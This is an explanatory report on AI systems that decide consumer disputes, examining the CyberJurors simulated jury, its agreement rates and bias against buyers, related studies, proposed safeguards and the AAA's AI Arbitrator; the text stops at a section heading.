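# AI verdicts in consumer disputes: scope of use, access, personal data, transparency and accountability

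## Automated verdicts in consumer disputes and the safeguards proposed for them

An automated verdict is a decision for one side of a dispute that is produced by software, whether or not a person confirms it. Consumer disputes are usually between a buyer and a seller, over whether the buyer gets a small sum back. Online marketplaces, arbitration bodies and complaint schemes have begun to use or test AI for such decisions, mostly within online dispute resolution (ODR), which means settling disputes through an online system, with or without AI. Alternative dispute resolution (ADR) means settling disputes outside court, for example by arbitration, mediation or a complaint to an ombudsman. Developers and professional bodies have proposed safeguards for automated verdicts, including limits on the disputes a system may handle, control over who can use it, removal of personal data, and openness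 towards the parties.

### Who can decide a small dispute

*CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automating verdicts in consumer disputes, uses the example of a dispute over a second-hand vacuum cleaner. The buyer complains on delivery that it will not charge, and sends a video showing the battery at 2% and a flashing indicator light. The seller responds with a video from before the sale that shows it charging normally. Both videos may be genuine, since a battery can fail in the post. Four kinds of forum could decide who bears the loss.

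| Forum | Who pays for the procedure | Does the result bind? | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform dispute process (the marketplace's own procedure for refunds and returns) | The operator, out of its general income | Yes, on the platform; a court may still see the case differently | The operator, directly |
| ADR entity (a body that an EU member state has listed as meeting the quality rules for consumer ADR) | Mostly traders or public funds; the consumer pays little or nothing | It depends on the scheme: some bind the trader, others only recommend | The trader |
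| Arbitrator | The parties, in shares that the arbitration rules fix | Yes, on both sides | The loser; failing that, a court at the winner's request |
| Small-claims court | The claimant pays a fee and can often recover it from the loser | Yes | The loser; failing that, court officers at the winner's request |

The last column matters most to the buyer. A buyer who wins in court must start a second procedure to collect if the seller ignores the judgment. A marketplace operator often still holds the payment and can move it at once. On Taobao, Alibaba's large Chinese marketplace, the operator can freeze the disputed money, take money from a seller's deposit, lower the ratings of the users involved or bar the losing party from the platform, Sixth Tone reports. These powers make the platform's dispute process quick and effective, but they also mean that the operator can enforce a mistaken decision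 just as quickly.

The operator also designs the procedure. In *Rushed Justice*, Hu and Lee (2025) use a game-theoretic model to compare two designs common on second-hand platforms, a swift process that barely involves the seller and a comprehensive one that requires both sides to take part. They consider the choice important beyond convenience because it influences how sellers manage the quality of what they sell.

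An ADR entity is more independent of the marketplace, but it can't take every case. The EU's rules on consumer ADR cover complaints against traders, so the entity would normally turn the case away if the vacuum cleaner came from a private seller. Where a scheme does apply, it can work well for the consumer. AviationADR, a British scheme for complaints about airlines and airports, is free for passengers and can award up to £25,000. Its member companies are bound by their membership contract to carry out its decisions, according to the *Guidelines on online alternative dispute resolution* (2024) from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice.

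Arbitration or a court case over a used vacuum cleaner can easily take more money and time than the machine is worth. In *Transaction assurance in E-commerce* (2025), a standard on online dispute resolution (ODR) for online sales, the International Organization for Standardization takes the view that traditional litigation and in-person alternative dispute resolution (ADR) cannot substantially resolve e-commerce disputes. This is a fair description of disputes over cheap purchases, but too sweeping for expensive ones. Many of the cheap disputes never need a third party to decide them. Taborda (2023), in *Technology and the Future of Online Dispute Resolution (ODR) Platforms*, a report for the UN trade body UNCTAD, cites the online scheme of Brazil's consumer secretariat, where more than 90 percent of disputes end successfully within five days without the secretariat's direct involvement.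 On a marketplace, the many small disputes that remain unresolved usually go to the operator.

### Crowdsourced juries, and why platforms want to automate them

*Crowd-Judging on Two-Sided Platforms* (2023), a study of data from Taobao, reports that platforms commonly leave disputes between buyers and sellers to their customer service departments or to outside firms. Taobao added the crowdsourced jury, a panel of platform users who decide a dispute by majority vote. Under the system Alibaba set up in 2012, Liu writes in *You Be the Judge*, the buyer and seller first negotiate. If they fail and do not want to go to court, they can ask either a Taobao employee or a jury to decide.

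The juries at first heard only cases in which a merchant contested a penalty that Taobao had imposed for breaking the site's rules. In June 2013 Taobao extended them to consumer complaints, and volunteers took over some of the minor ones. *How Taobao Is Crowdsourcing Justice in Online Shopping Disputes*, published by Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, attributes the change to workload. Taobao's customer service department had about 1,000 employees, roughly 400 of whom worked on complaints, while Alibaba's platforms together had handled more than 12.7 billion transactions in the previous year. The two figures do not cover quite the same sites, but if only one transaction in ten thousand had led to a complaint, each of the 400 would have faced some 3,000 cases a year.

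Chinese food-delivery apps have since adopted the idea. Their users vote on unwanted ingredients, late deliveries and hostile restaurant reviews, and over 6 million people have registered as "cyber jurors", as Sixth Tone's *Eat, Click, Judge* reports. The second-hand platform in the vacuum cleaner case assigns 17 anonymous jurors at random. Each juror reviews the evidence, votes and gives reasons independently. After all 17 have voted, the platform announces the verdict and transfers the money. The jurors sided with the buyer, applying the platform's rules, under which a defect reported immediately on receipt outweighed the seller's proof from before the sale.

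A jury of volunteers costs less than a department of employees and, as Zhang and Yang point out in *Crowd-judging*, resolves cases faster. But jurors serve in their spare time, and filling a panel typically takes several days for each dispute, as Sun and colleagues note. Juries, which platforms adopted to relieve a bottleneck, now cause delays of their own. Software needs no recruiting and can run at any hour. In *CyberJurors*, a language model plays all 17 jurors, and in tests on past cases its majority matched the human majority about 73% of the time. The researchers did not connect it to a live marketplace, but they hope it will eventually be an efficient alternative to human panels.

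### Organising, recommending, deciding

AI can take very different parts in a dispute, and the risk to the parties depends heavily on which one it has.

Software can organise the file by asking the parties what happened, sorting their documents and sending the case to the right procedure. CEPEJ recommends this step, which it calls triage, and considers it particularly valuable for people without a lawyer, who need help setting out their claim. A human still decides the case, but the software's summary can put a party at a disadvantage. If it leaves out the flashing light on the vacuum cleaner, a decision-maker who relies on it starts from a weaker case for the buyer.

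AI can also draft or recommend a decision. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large US arbitration body, has an "AI Arbitrator" that evaluates the merits of a dispute and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and finalises. Another AAA tool, the Resolution Simulator, gives legal teams a non-binding simulated decision before formal proceedings begin. *Cyberweek 2026* (2026), a web page of the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes both tools. *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that in February 2026 the AAA was using the AI Arbitrator only for construction disputes that it decides on documents alone. A building contractor with a lawyer and a written contract is much better placed to spot a bad draft than a consumer with a phone video.

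Finally, AI can decide disputes. According to Taborda, the most automated form of consumer ODR is also the most controversial. The platform feeds the parties' positions and interests into algorithms and proposes a solution based on precedent, with no human interaction. The proposal becomes a decision once the operator carries it out without asking anyone.

The software itself often does not determine which of these roles it plays. *CyberJurors* outputs the name of a winner and a written summary of reasons. An operator could show both to a customer service employee as advice, or could send the result directly to the payment system. The model and its error rate would be the same in either case, but the losing party's position would be quite different. A useful statement of a system's scope of use (the stated limits on which disputes it may handle, in what role, and what its output may be used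 for) therefore has to name the role.

### What the developers of CyberJurors propose

Sun and colleagues address the risks of their system in an impact statement, a paragraph on ethical consequences. Their academic committee approved the collection of the cases, and the researchers removed names, contact details and addresses and kept only content relevant to the disputes. They conclude that this eliminates the risk of privacy infringement, which is a strong claim for files that contain chat messages, photographs and videos.

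For use in real disputes, the researchers call transparency and strict governance "essential to mitigate potential misuse". They ask for a clearly defined scope of use, "ethical boundaries to avoid unintended societal harm", and access control, meaning rules and technical barriers that limit who may run, query, read or change a system and its data. They commit to these principles and to lawful, compliant research.

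The proposed safeguards cover sensible topics but include almost no detail on how to implement them. The researchers do not specify which disputes should stay out of scope, who should control access, what buyers and sellers should be told about the system, or where the ethical boundaries lie. They also do not mention liability or appeal, although a user who loses before Taobao's human jury can ask employees to re-examine the case. Some of these omissions are excusable, because the researchers built a research system and cannot write a marketplace's terms of service. But they leave all the practical work to an operator that has made no commitments.

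### What professional and intergovernmental bodies add

ODR practitioners have written more detailed rules. In May 2022, NCTDR and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution (ICODR) issued standards that cover AI along with other technology. Platforms must be open to audit, and users must be able to see the audit. People must oversee the outcomes, the process that leads to them when AI is involved, and the division of control between human and machine. Providers must disclose how far technology influenced the result and which measures of accuracy their auditors use. A marketplace that followed these standards would have to tell the vacuum cleaner's seller that software had decided the case and how accurate that software had proved to be.

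The standards' weakness is enforcement, because providers certify themselves. The self-certification commits them to answer inquiries about how they comply, but NCTDR states on its public list of providers that neither body audits those listed. In March 2025 ISO adopted the standards as the basic principles of its own document. This made them more relevant to consumer disputes, because the ISO document directly addresses e-commerce operators, including marketplaces that run their own dispute process. ISO also added practical instructions on protecting personal information and on who may see case records. However, it changed "must" to "should", and ISO standards are voluntary.

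In April 2026 UMass Amherst (2026) announced new guidance from NCTDR and ICODR, this time for judges, attorneys, mediators and arbitrators. It advises them to disclose their use of AI, understand the systems they rely on, protect sensitive information and keep consistent human oversight. It also includes a checklist to help them examine a tool before they use it. The most valuable addition is a rule that practitioners remain responsible for any decision made with the help of AI. *CyberJurors* has no equivalent rule. The rule works for an arbitrator who signs a draft award, but it has little effect on a platform where software picks the winner and no practitioner takes part. A dispute over a vacuum cleaner is most likely to end up on such a platform.

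The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, starts from the right to a fair trial. Its *Online Dispute Resolution Mechanisms in Civil and Administrative Court Proceedings* (2021) recommends that courts notify the parties when they intend to process a case with AI and give sufficient reasons for the decision. Where national law allows purely automated decisions, a judge should be able to review them, which is the clearest right of appeal in any of these documents. The authorities that control the data should restrict access to it and its reuse, and outsourcing the technology should not lead to personal data being processed for commercial purposes.

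Of the proposed safeguards, the Council of Europe's guidelines are the furthest removed from marketplace disputes because the Council wrote them for courts. It defines a court as an independent body, established by law, that issues binding decisions. A platform's jury does not meet that definition, even if its verdicts feel final to a seller. The guidelines are a practical tool for member states, which may extend them to ADR, and are not binding even on courts. The European Convention on Human Rights, which underlies them, does bind those states.

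CEPEJ filled part of the gap in December 2023, when it adopted its guidelines for online ADR. They cover private providers but not arbitration. Under the guidelines, providers should tell the parties what role AI plays in the procedure and whether it is involved in resolving the case. Participation should be voluntary in line with national rules, and nobody should lose access to a court by taking part. CEPEJ treats AI in mediation as a complement to the human mediator, so its guidelines are less useful for procedures with no human involved. They are also soft law. A marketplace does not break any rule merely by ignoring the documents in this group, and its binding duties come from legislation such as the EU's data protection and AI rules.

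### The harms behind the safeguards

The most obvious harm from an automated verdict is a wrong outcome. For example, a seller might have to refund a buyer who damaged a working vacuum cleaner, or a buyer who received a broken one might get nothing. Human jurors and customer service staff make such mistakes too, so a fair assessment of automated verdicts should measure how many mistakes they add or remove, and in which cases.

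Bias towards one side is harder to see, because each verdict may look reasonable on its own. Zhang and Yang raise the concern that jurors favour their own group, whether buyers or sellers. Since most users of a marketplace are buyers, this could shift the overall results in buyers' favour, and software that learns to imitate such juries may well learn the same bias. The operator also has its own interests, since it could earn more by pleasing one group of users than another. *How Does Alibaba Dispute Work* (Yu, 2021) points out that Alibaba is both service provider and judge in the disputes it handles. In slides published by Santa Clara University (2026), Colin Rule, who heads the ODR company ODR.com, says "it's easy to build an online kangaroo court" and warns designers about perverse incentives.

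A case file can also expose details of people's private lives. To prove that a vacuum cleaner will not charge, for example, a buyer films it at home and uploads the video with the chat history and perhaps a photograph of the parcel showing its address label. Jurors see this material now, whereas an automated system may pass it to a model supplier and keep it for training.

Case files and verdicts can also be used for other purposes, so developers ask for a defined scope. An operator that built a tool for refunds on household goods might apply it to disputes over expensive watches, or use a record of lost cases to decide which sellers to ban. The error rate and the parties' consent would apply only to the original purpose.

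A person who loses a dispute needs someone to complain to. At least three organisations may be involved in an automated verdict: the marketplace that moved the money, the developer that built the system, and the company that supplied the language model. *CyberJurors*, for instance, runs on a Google model. Unless someone has settled in advance which organisation must reopen the case and which must pay, each can refer the person who lost to the others.

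## How an AI jury decides a case, and how often it errs

*CyberJurors* simulates 17 jurors who vote on a dispute in up to three rounds. They all run on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with different instructions. The model receives the product information, the chat history, and the text, photographs and videos that each side submitted. Each juror votes for the buyer or the seller and gives reasons, and the majority in the last round decides the case.

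### The steps one juror follows

To simulate a juror, the model first reads only the case's text (the product information, the chat and the parties' written claims). It extracts what the buyer wants, what the seller wants and what they disagree about. In the vacuum cleaner dispute, they disagree about whether the machine would charge when it arrived.

The juror then examines each side's evidence separately. It selects the submission whose written description suggests the most useful images, inspects those images or video frames, and notes any detail that helps that side. It also rates how strongly the material supports the claim and judges whether it is sufficient. If it is not, the juror selects another submission, up to three per side. Sun and colleagues designed this loop because the files are long, averaging 14 images per case, and models that process everything at once tend to miss the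 detail that matters.

The limit of three may hurt buyers. In the test data, buyers submitted 5.5 pieces of evidence on average and sellers 2.5, so a juror can examine everything from a typical seller but little more than half of what a typical buyer sent. Different jurors may pick different pieces, which would reduce the problem. Sun and colleagues do not test whether the limit causes buyers to lose cases. Jurors also see at most 30 frames of a video, taken at even intervals. In a two-minute video, that is one frame every four seconds, so the buyer's flashing indicator light could easily look steady or off.

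Next, the model lists the strengths and weaknesses of each side's position and looks for contradictions between the two. In the vacuum cleaner case, both videos can be genuine, so the verdict depends on which should count for more.

In the final step the juror votes. The prompt for this step contains the analysis so far, a set of written rules and, after the first round, the views of other jurors.

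### From one juror to seventeen

Each juror has a persona with a name, gender, age, occupation, character traits and interests. The model is instructed to give a verdict that reflects this person's background, life experience and "cognitive biases". Each juror follows some of the others in a small social network and receives their reasons from the previous round. After every round, the model writes a summary of the whole discussion, which all 17 jurors receive before they vote again. Voting ends early once more than 80% of the jurors (at least 14 of the 17) agree.

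The platform's human jurors vote without conferring, while the simulated jurors are told the majority's position and instructed not to follow it blindly. So the simulated discussion is better seen as a way to get more accurate answers from a model than as a copy of the real procedure.

The AI jurors also receive rules drawn from past cases. For each of about 3,000 decided disputes, a language model reads the claims, the human jurors' reasons and the result, and writes two to four general rules. One example in the instructions says that a "non-returnable" clause generally does not hold if the product has significant undisclosed defects. For a new dispute, the software finds the most similar past case and gives each juror up to three of its rules, choosing those closest to the juror's persona. Sun and colleagues compare this to precedent in common law. The comparison is generous, because a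 judge writes the reasons for a precedent and a party can contest them, while these rules are a model's paraphrase of what volunteers thought.

Sun and colleagues added the components one at a time to measure how each changed the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the AI picks the same side as the human decision-makers. (Their paper calls this accuracy.) On 986 validation cases, the bare model agreed with the human jury 54.2% of the time. Adding the written rules raised the rate to 58.8%, structured reasoning to 64.1%, repeated selection of evidence to 67.3%, the AI jury to 70.2%, and precedents to 72.5%.

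Most of the improvement therefore came before there was a jury. A single juror used about a seventeenth as many tokens (the units of text and image data by which suppliers bill) as the full jury, so an operator concerned about cost might be tempted to use just one. Sun and colleagues defend the full jury because, they say, they wanted to reproduce how 17 people vote as well as who wins.

### Eight rules, most of which limit refunds

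Every juror votes under the same eight written rules, which Sun and colleagues print in full. Five of them limit refunds:

- A buyer can return goods only if they seriously fail to match the description, have serious quality problems, or come from a seller who deliberately concealed the truth (or in similar cases), and only with conclusive evidence.
- If the goods match the description and the seller disclosed what had to be disclosed, the buyer cannot return them unless there are special circumstances.
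- Some defects and signs of use are normal in second-hand goods. A description such as "almost brand new" is not a misdescription unless the quality problem is major, or the wear is obvious and the seller did not mention it.
- A buyer who saw the product information and pictures of the item in the chat before ordering has accepted the product as described.
- A buyer who did not read the listing and chat carefully should normally lose, regardless of whether the description was detailed.

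The remaining three concern evidence. Written descriptions and inspection reports in the chat carry more weight than display pictures, jurors must check whether either party fabricated its evidence, and they should judge the goods by their condition at shipping and on receipt.

These rules are reasonable for a market in used goods, where a buyer cannot expect perfection. But they put the burden of proof on the buyer, and the last of the five is harsh, because jurors can use it to blame a buyer for not reading a description that contained very little. The list also omits the rule that decided the vacuum cleaner case, on promptly reported defects. A simulated juror would have to get that rule from a precedent or the model's general knowledge.

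Other Chinese platforms have a different reputation. A merchant interviewed for *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) complained that sellers cannot win appeals because "the rules are weighted toward the consumer". Whoever writes the prompt for a simulated jury chooses which set of rules it follows, since neither is the natural one.

### The cases in VerdictBench

Sun and colleagues tested the system on VerdictBench, a collection of 6,000 real disputes from a second-hand platform. They recruited 14 volunteers with higher education who had served as jurors. Between May and December 2025, they collected the cases these volunteers had reviewed. They then discarded duplicates and cases with missing or unusable material, which reduced 8,471 candidate records to 6,000. Each case includes the votes of all 17 human jurors.

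Sellers won 62.6% of the cases. Their share was highest for virtual goods and services, at 75.9%, and lowest for digital products and appliances, at 55.9%. Sun and colleagues suggest that sellers know the platform's conventions better and keep better evidence. The amount of evidence, measured by number of submissions, text length or number of images, made no visible difference to the result, so buyers apparently gained little from their extra effort.

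Many of the disputes were easy for the human jurors, but they were unanimous in only 13.9% of cases. In 9.1% they split 9 to 8, so one changed vote would have reversed the verdict.

The collection is large and unusually realistic, but it comes from one platform and contains only disputes that reached a jury. It leaves out buyers who settled with the seller or gave up.

### How often the verdicts match

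Sun and colleagues used about half the cases to build the precedents, a sixth for validation and the remaining 2,005 for the final test. *CyberJurors* agreed with the human jury in 72.92% of the test cases. AgentCourt, which simulates a courtroom with opposing lawyers, agreed in 66.73%, and ChatEval, in which several copies of a model debate a question, agreed in 65.89%. The best single model, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed in 63.54%, and GPT-5.2 in only 48.33%.

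These rates are less impressive when compared with a program that always chooses the seller. Sellers won 1,258 of the 2,005 test cases and buyers 747, so that program would score 62.7%. Only two of the 14 single models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2-Chat, did better. Gemini's lead over the program was only 16 cases, which could easily be due to chance. *CyberJurors* scored 73%, a clear improvement of about ten points over the program.

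The comparison also favours *CyberJurors* because Sun and colleagues gave the single models a short prompt that asked for a decision and a reason but left out the eight rules, so those models had to guess the platform's conventions. Adding the rules to the bare Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite raised its score by 4.6 points in the validation test. Gemini 3 Pro might have gained a similar amount, but there is no figure for it.

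Images helped surprisingly little. Models that received the photographs and videos agreed with the jury in 53.0% of cases on average, compared with 55.8% for models that received only text. The two groups contain different models, so this does not prove that images do harm. The result is consistent with Sun and colleagues' explanation that current models lose track of the decisive detail in a long file. In a dispute over a hat, for example, Gemini detected the yellowing that the buyer complained about, but then generated an unfounded claim that the hat was "97% new" and decided wrongly.

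### Who loses when the AI is wrong

An overall agreement rate does not show how many errors go against each side. Sun and colleagues do not report this split for *CyberJurors*, so this report calculates it from two averages they published.

Let s be the share of seller-win cases in which the system also chose the seller, and b the share of buyer-win cases in which it also chose the buyer. The published average recall is the mean of the two shares, and the agreement rate weights them by the number of cases:

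(s + b) / 2 = 0.6999

(1,258s + 747b) / 2,005 = 0.7292

Solving the two equations gives s ≈ 0.815 and b ≈ 0.585. The system therefore wrongly decided against about 233 of the 1,258 sellers who had won before the human jury (about 19%) and about 310 of the 747 buyers who had won (about 41%). The error rate was more than twice as high for these buyers as for these sellers.

Sun and colleagues also report an average precision of 0.710, which is consistent with these values of s and b. If the values are right, the system chose the seller in about 1,335 cases and was right in 76.8% of them, and chose the buyer in about 670 and was right in 65.2%. The average of these two percentages is 71.0%.

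The same method works for the other systems in the test.

| System | Agreement rate | Seller wins it matched | Buyer wins it matched | Sellers who wrongly lose | Buyers who wrongly lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the seller | 62.7% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 747 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.3% | 45.1% | 53.8% | 691 | 345 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 52.9% | 81.4% | 592 | 139 |
| ChatEval | 65.9% | 63.3% | 70.3% | 462 | 222 |
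| AgentCourt | 66.7% | 75.7% | 51.6% | 305 | 362 |
| *CyberJurors* | 72.9% | 81.5% | 58.5% | 233 | 310 |

"Wrongly" here means only that the human jury decided the other way.

Sun and colleagues describe the single models as biased towards buyers. The table supports this for Gemini 3 Pro, which wrongly ruled against more than four sellers for every buyer it wrongly ruled against. The bias was extreme in some models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was 66.5 percentage points more likely to match the jury when buyers had won by one vote than when sellers had. *CyberJurors* is supposed to correct this bias, and its gap between the two kinds of case is much smaller but favours sellers. Compared with Gemini 3 Pro, it wrongly rules against about 360 fewer sellers and about 170 more buyers.

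The simulated jury agreed with the human majority in only 36.8% of the cases that buyers had won by 11 votes to 6 after the first round. Discussion raised agreement by 9.2 percentage points, to 46%, so the simulated jury still decided more than half of these cases for the seller, although the human majority was not especially narrow.

The cause is uncertain. The most obvious possible causes are the refund rules and the precedents, which come from cases that sellers mostly won. The limit on evidence could also contribute. The cause matters to a platform because it could rewrite a rule quickly, but a bias learned from thousands of past verdicts would be much harder to remove. An operator that advertised "73% accuracy" would be overstating the accuracy buyers can expect.

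### What a match with the jury is worth

All of these rates compare the software's verdicts with the votes of human juries. A court applying consumer law might decide differently, and jurors may favour their own group, as Zhang and Yang warned. If a jury was wrong, software that agreed with it is still counted as correct, and the software may have had the better answer in some of the 543 mismatches. The 27% figure is therefore a rate of disagreement, and the true error rate could be higher or lower.

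Human jurors also disagree with each other. The recruited volunteers had voted for the eventual winner in 80.3% of the cases they reviewed. If they were typical jurors, the average majority was between 13 and 14 votes out of 17. Their own votes probably counted towards the verdicts, but this would raise their score by at most a few percentage points, because one vote can be decisive only in a 9 to 8 case. The average volunteer therefore predicted the human majority better than the entire simulated jury did. Sun and colleagues point out that their system did better than the volunteers when its 17 jurors were unanimous, but this compares its most confident verdicts with all of the volunteers' votes.

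VerdictBench has only one human jury per case, so it does not measure how often a second panel of 17 people would reach the same verdict. That rate would be useful to know, because no software can be expected to agree with a jury more often than another jury would. In the closest cases, two juries might agree little more than half the time.

The simulated vote counts are a poor guide to how divided people would be. They differed from the human counts by 4.7 votes on average, which is a lot in a jury of 17. The simulated jurors tend to agree too much, as one might expect from copies of a single model that read the same summary. A human vote of 10 to 7 could easily become 15 to 2, and a party who saw the simulated count would think the case was much clearer than it was.

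The same case may not get the same verdict twice, because the model's settings allow some random variation in its output. Sun and colleagues ran each system five times on the same 100 cases and applied Cochran's Q, a statistical test that compares the number of successes across repeated runs. *CyberJurors* had the highest P-value of all the systems, 0.91, which they interpret as a sign of stability.

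Cochran's Q test does not show how often the software changes its verdict in the same case, which is what matters to a party. Suppose that each of the five runs agrees with the jury in 73 cases out of 100. The test then finds no difference between the runs, even if the software reversed itself in dozens of cases and the gains and losses cancelled out. A high P-value shows only that the test found no difference in the totals. The seller of the vacuum cleaner would want to know how many of the 100 disputes had the same winner in all five runs, a simple count that could have been published alongside the test.

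### Newer models and other kinds of dispute

The models in this comparison are no longer the strongest, and *CyberJurors* runs on a small, cheap one. Newer models would probably examine images better and lose fewer details, but they are less certain to treat the two sides more evenly.

A smaller experiment with later models gives some reason for doubt. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, a Wolters Kluwer article by three people from Kleros, a company that provides crowdsourced juries, describes a test on 99 real disputes between the Latin American cryptocurrency exchange Lemon and its customers. The models received the same instructions and decision rules as the Kleros jurors who had already decided the cases. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in only 3 cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the jurors' result.

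The Kleros team then gave the same cases to the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, which reached the same decision in 88. Of the 11 decisions that changed, ten moved from the customer to the company, and the company's share of wins rose from 86% to 95%. The team found from the model's reasons that the newer version applied the burden of proof more strictly. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no authentication evidence linking the charge to the customer. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong sign of fraud. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak but ruled that the customer had not proved the claim.

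Either reading is defensible, so a strict one is not necessarily an error. But a routine software update changed who won in one case out of nine, even though nobody had changed the rules. An error rate measured on one version of a model may therefore be badly out of date for the next.

Kleros has a commercial interest in juries with many members, and the article recommends panels of several models. The sample is also small. Still, the models in the article leaned towards the company, while the single models on VerdictBench leaned towards the buyer. The disputes were different, and the models on VerdictBench had no rules to apply. It is unsafe to assume that language models naturally side with consumers or with businesses.

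Agreement can be much higher where the facts are public. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) examines disputes on Polymarket, a site where users bet on real events. If users disagree about what happened, holders of a digital token vote on the answer through a system called UMA. Advanced models with controlled access to public information closely matched the results of these votes and gave stable answers. The models could look up whether an event had taken place, but a search cannot establish whether a second-hand vacuum cleaner charged on the day it arrived. In that kind of dispute, a model has to rely on the buyer and seller, who both have money at stake.

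### Predicting the decision to help a person make it

Researchers were predicting marketplace verdicts before language models could process a case file. In *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (2020), Tsurel, Doron and colleagues used 72,023 eBay disputes from 2010 to 2019 in which one of eBay's human arbitrators had ruled for the buyer or the seller. Sellers had won 59.6% of them. The researchers described each dispute with 937 facts, such as the price, the type of complaint, both users' account histories and a score for the messages they exchanged. Their best program, a large set of decision trees, correctly predicted the arbitrator's ruling in 86% of cases.

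This improves on always choosing the seller by much more than *CyberJurors* did, but the task was more predictable. eBay's arbitrators followed detailed guidelines, and team leaders told the researchers that different arbitrators would usually agree. The program also had a lot of information about the people involved. The most informative fact was which party had first escalated the dispute. The seller's country and whether eBay had confirmed the seller's account were also useful. When the program used only the messages, the agreement rate fell to 67%.

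Account history can be relevant evidence. In one eBay case, a buyer who claimed to have received an empty box instead of a phone had eight similar claims open, and the arbitrator rejected the claim because of the fraud risk. It is much harder to justify deciding a case by the seller's country. A program can predict verdicts accurately using reasons that nobody should use to decide a case, and its agreement rate doesn't show whether it is doing so.

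The eBay program did worse on appealed cases. Tsurel and colleagues report 96% agreement where nobody had appealed, 88% after one appeal and 80% after two. These figures do not fit the overall rate, because weighting them by the reported shares of cases gives an average of at least 92%. The downward trend is still plausible, since appealed cases tend to be harder and second arbitrators often reversed the original decision, sometimes based on new information. The researchers intended the program to give human arbitrators a first estimate and the facts that had most influenced it.

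*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate assistant built around language models. The system first sorts a dispute into agreed facts, points of disagreement, demands, arguments and relevant law. It then rates each argument as strong or weak, recommends accepting or rejecting each demand, and names the "stronger party". The researchers insist that this label does not name the winner. A human decision-maker still has to choose the winner and can accept some demands from each side, which is closer to how many disputes end than a vote for the buyer or the seller.

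*DRAssist* compared AI models' answers with reasoned legal decisions in 104 car insurance disputes from India's national consumer commission and 351 disputes over internet domain names. In the insurance cases, a combination of three models identified the winner 80% of the time, compared with 66% for always choosing the customer. It was much less useful on individual demands, scoring 61% against 60% for always giving the most common answer. In the domain name cases, the best model reached 73%, against 67% for always choosing the complainant.

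These results probably overstate how well the assistant would do with a new dispute. Its summaries came from published decisions, in which a judge had already sorted the facts. The researchers removed the outcome before asking for a prediction, but a judge's account of the facts often favours the result. They also relied on language models to extract the correct answers from the decisions.

All three models erred towards complainants in the domain name disputes, and one chose them in all but two of the 351 cases. Other mistakes began in the summary. In one insurance dispute, the summary listed among the insurer's arguments that the driver had held a valid licence and that the insurer had been told so, which actually helped the customer. The next step rated this argument as weak, so the assistant underestimated the insurer's case. A human would have spotted the mistake quickly by comparing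 the summary with the file, but could not have found it from the final recommendation alone.

Some case files lack information needed for a decision, and a better summary cannot supply it. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) studied appeals by sellers against a large e-commerce platform, a different kind of dispute in which the platform is a party. One employee had rejected each appeal, and a second reviewed the rejection, often reversing it after an additional check, such as looking up a supplier or verifying an invoice. A language model given only the original file has no access to the results of such a check, and tends to make up a plausible reason instead.

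Their system records which checks reviewers carried out in similar past cases. If an important check is missing, it can request more information instead of deciding. A language model alone agreed with the expert reviewers in 70.8% of cases. Modelling the checks and allowing requests for information raised this to 87.5%, and adding a store of past cases raised it to 95.8%. In live use the rate was 96.3%. These figures are not comparable with those of *CyberJurors*, which has to name a winner every time. Its jurors must vote even if they find the evidence insufficient.

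Du and colleagues also report that the experts would have approved every appeal the system approved. This protects the platform from reinstating dishonest sellers, but it does not show how many honest sellers had their appeals refused.

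## Limits on which disputes the system may decide

An operator can prevent some of these errors by keeping certain disputes away from the software. Sun and colleagues ask for a defined scope of use but leave others to define it. Outsiders can check whether an operator stays within its scope only if the operator has committed to a position on six points: the type of dispute, its value, the kind of evidence, the role of the AI, the consent of the parties, and the permitted later uses of the verdict. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has done so on all six for its AI Arbitrator, although some of its limits are much firmer than others.

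### How the AI Arbitrator handles a case

The AAA launched the tool in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. It trained the tool on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files online, pays $2,500 and agrees to the procedure. The other party then has ten business days to agree. Both sides upload their arguments, documents and legal authorities. The software summarises these submissions, and the parties can comment on the summaries. The software also picks the human arbitrator who will check its work, choosing from the AAA's roster. If a party objects to the arbitrator, for example because of bias, the AAA removes that person and the software picks another.

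The software next lists the key issues, which the arbitrator can edit, and analyses them. It then drafts an award that sets out brief reasons, any damages and the division of costs. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite the draft, and signs the final award. The award is due five business days after the parties' last chance to comment.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) describes the software's role in two ways. Under the Rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. On its *AI Arbitrator* page, the AAA advertises "100% Human Judgment" and says the tool does not decide cases on its own. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the parties cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed, because the AAA does not show them the draft. In *AI arbitrators*, the law firm Travers Smith asked whether human arbitrators would confirm the AI's decisions or overturn them.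 The AAA could answer this by publishing how often arbitrators change the winner or the amount.

In February 2026, three months after its launch, the tool had one case on its docket, according to The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, an interview with Bridget McCormack, who then headed the American Arbitration Association (AAA). The association handles more than half a million cases a year. Its page on the tool now advertises cost savings of 35–45% and 20–25% faster resolution, but does not give the number of cases decided.

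The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has extended the tool to commercial cases but not to consumer disputes. Its launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), mentions plans for more industries, other types of case and higher-value claims. Travers Smith named consumer contracts as a candidate for expansion. Claims about a tool's benefits can easily be extended along with its scope. The AAA now advertises savings for commercial and construction cases together, although the early results on the same page come from construction disputes.

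### Which limits bind the operator

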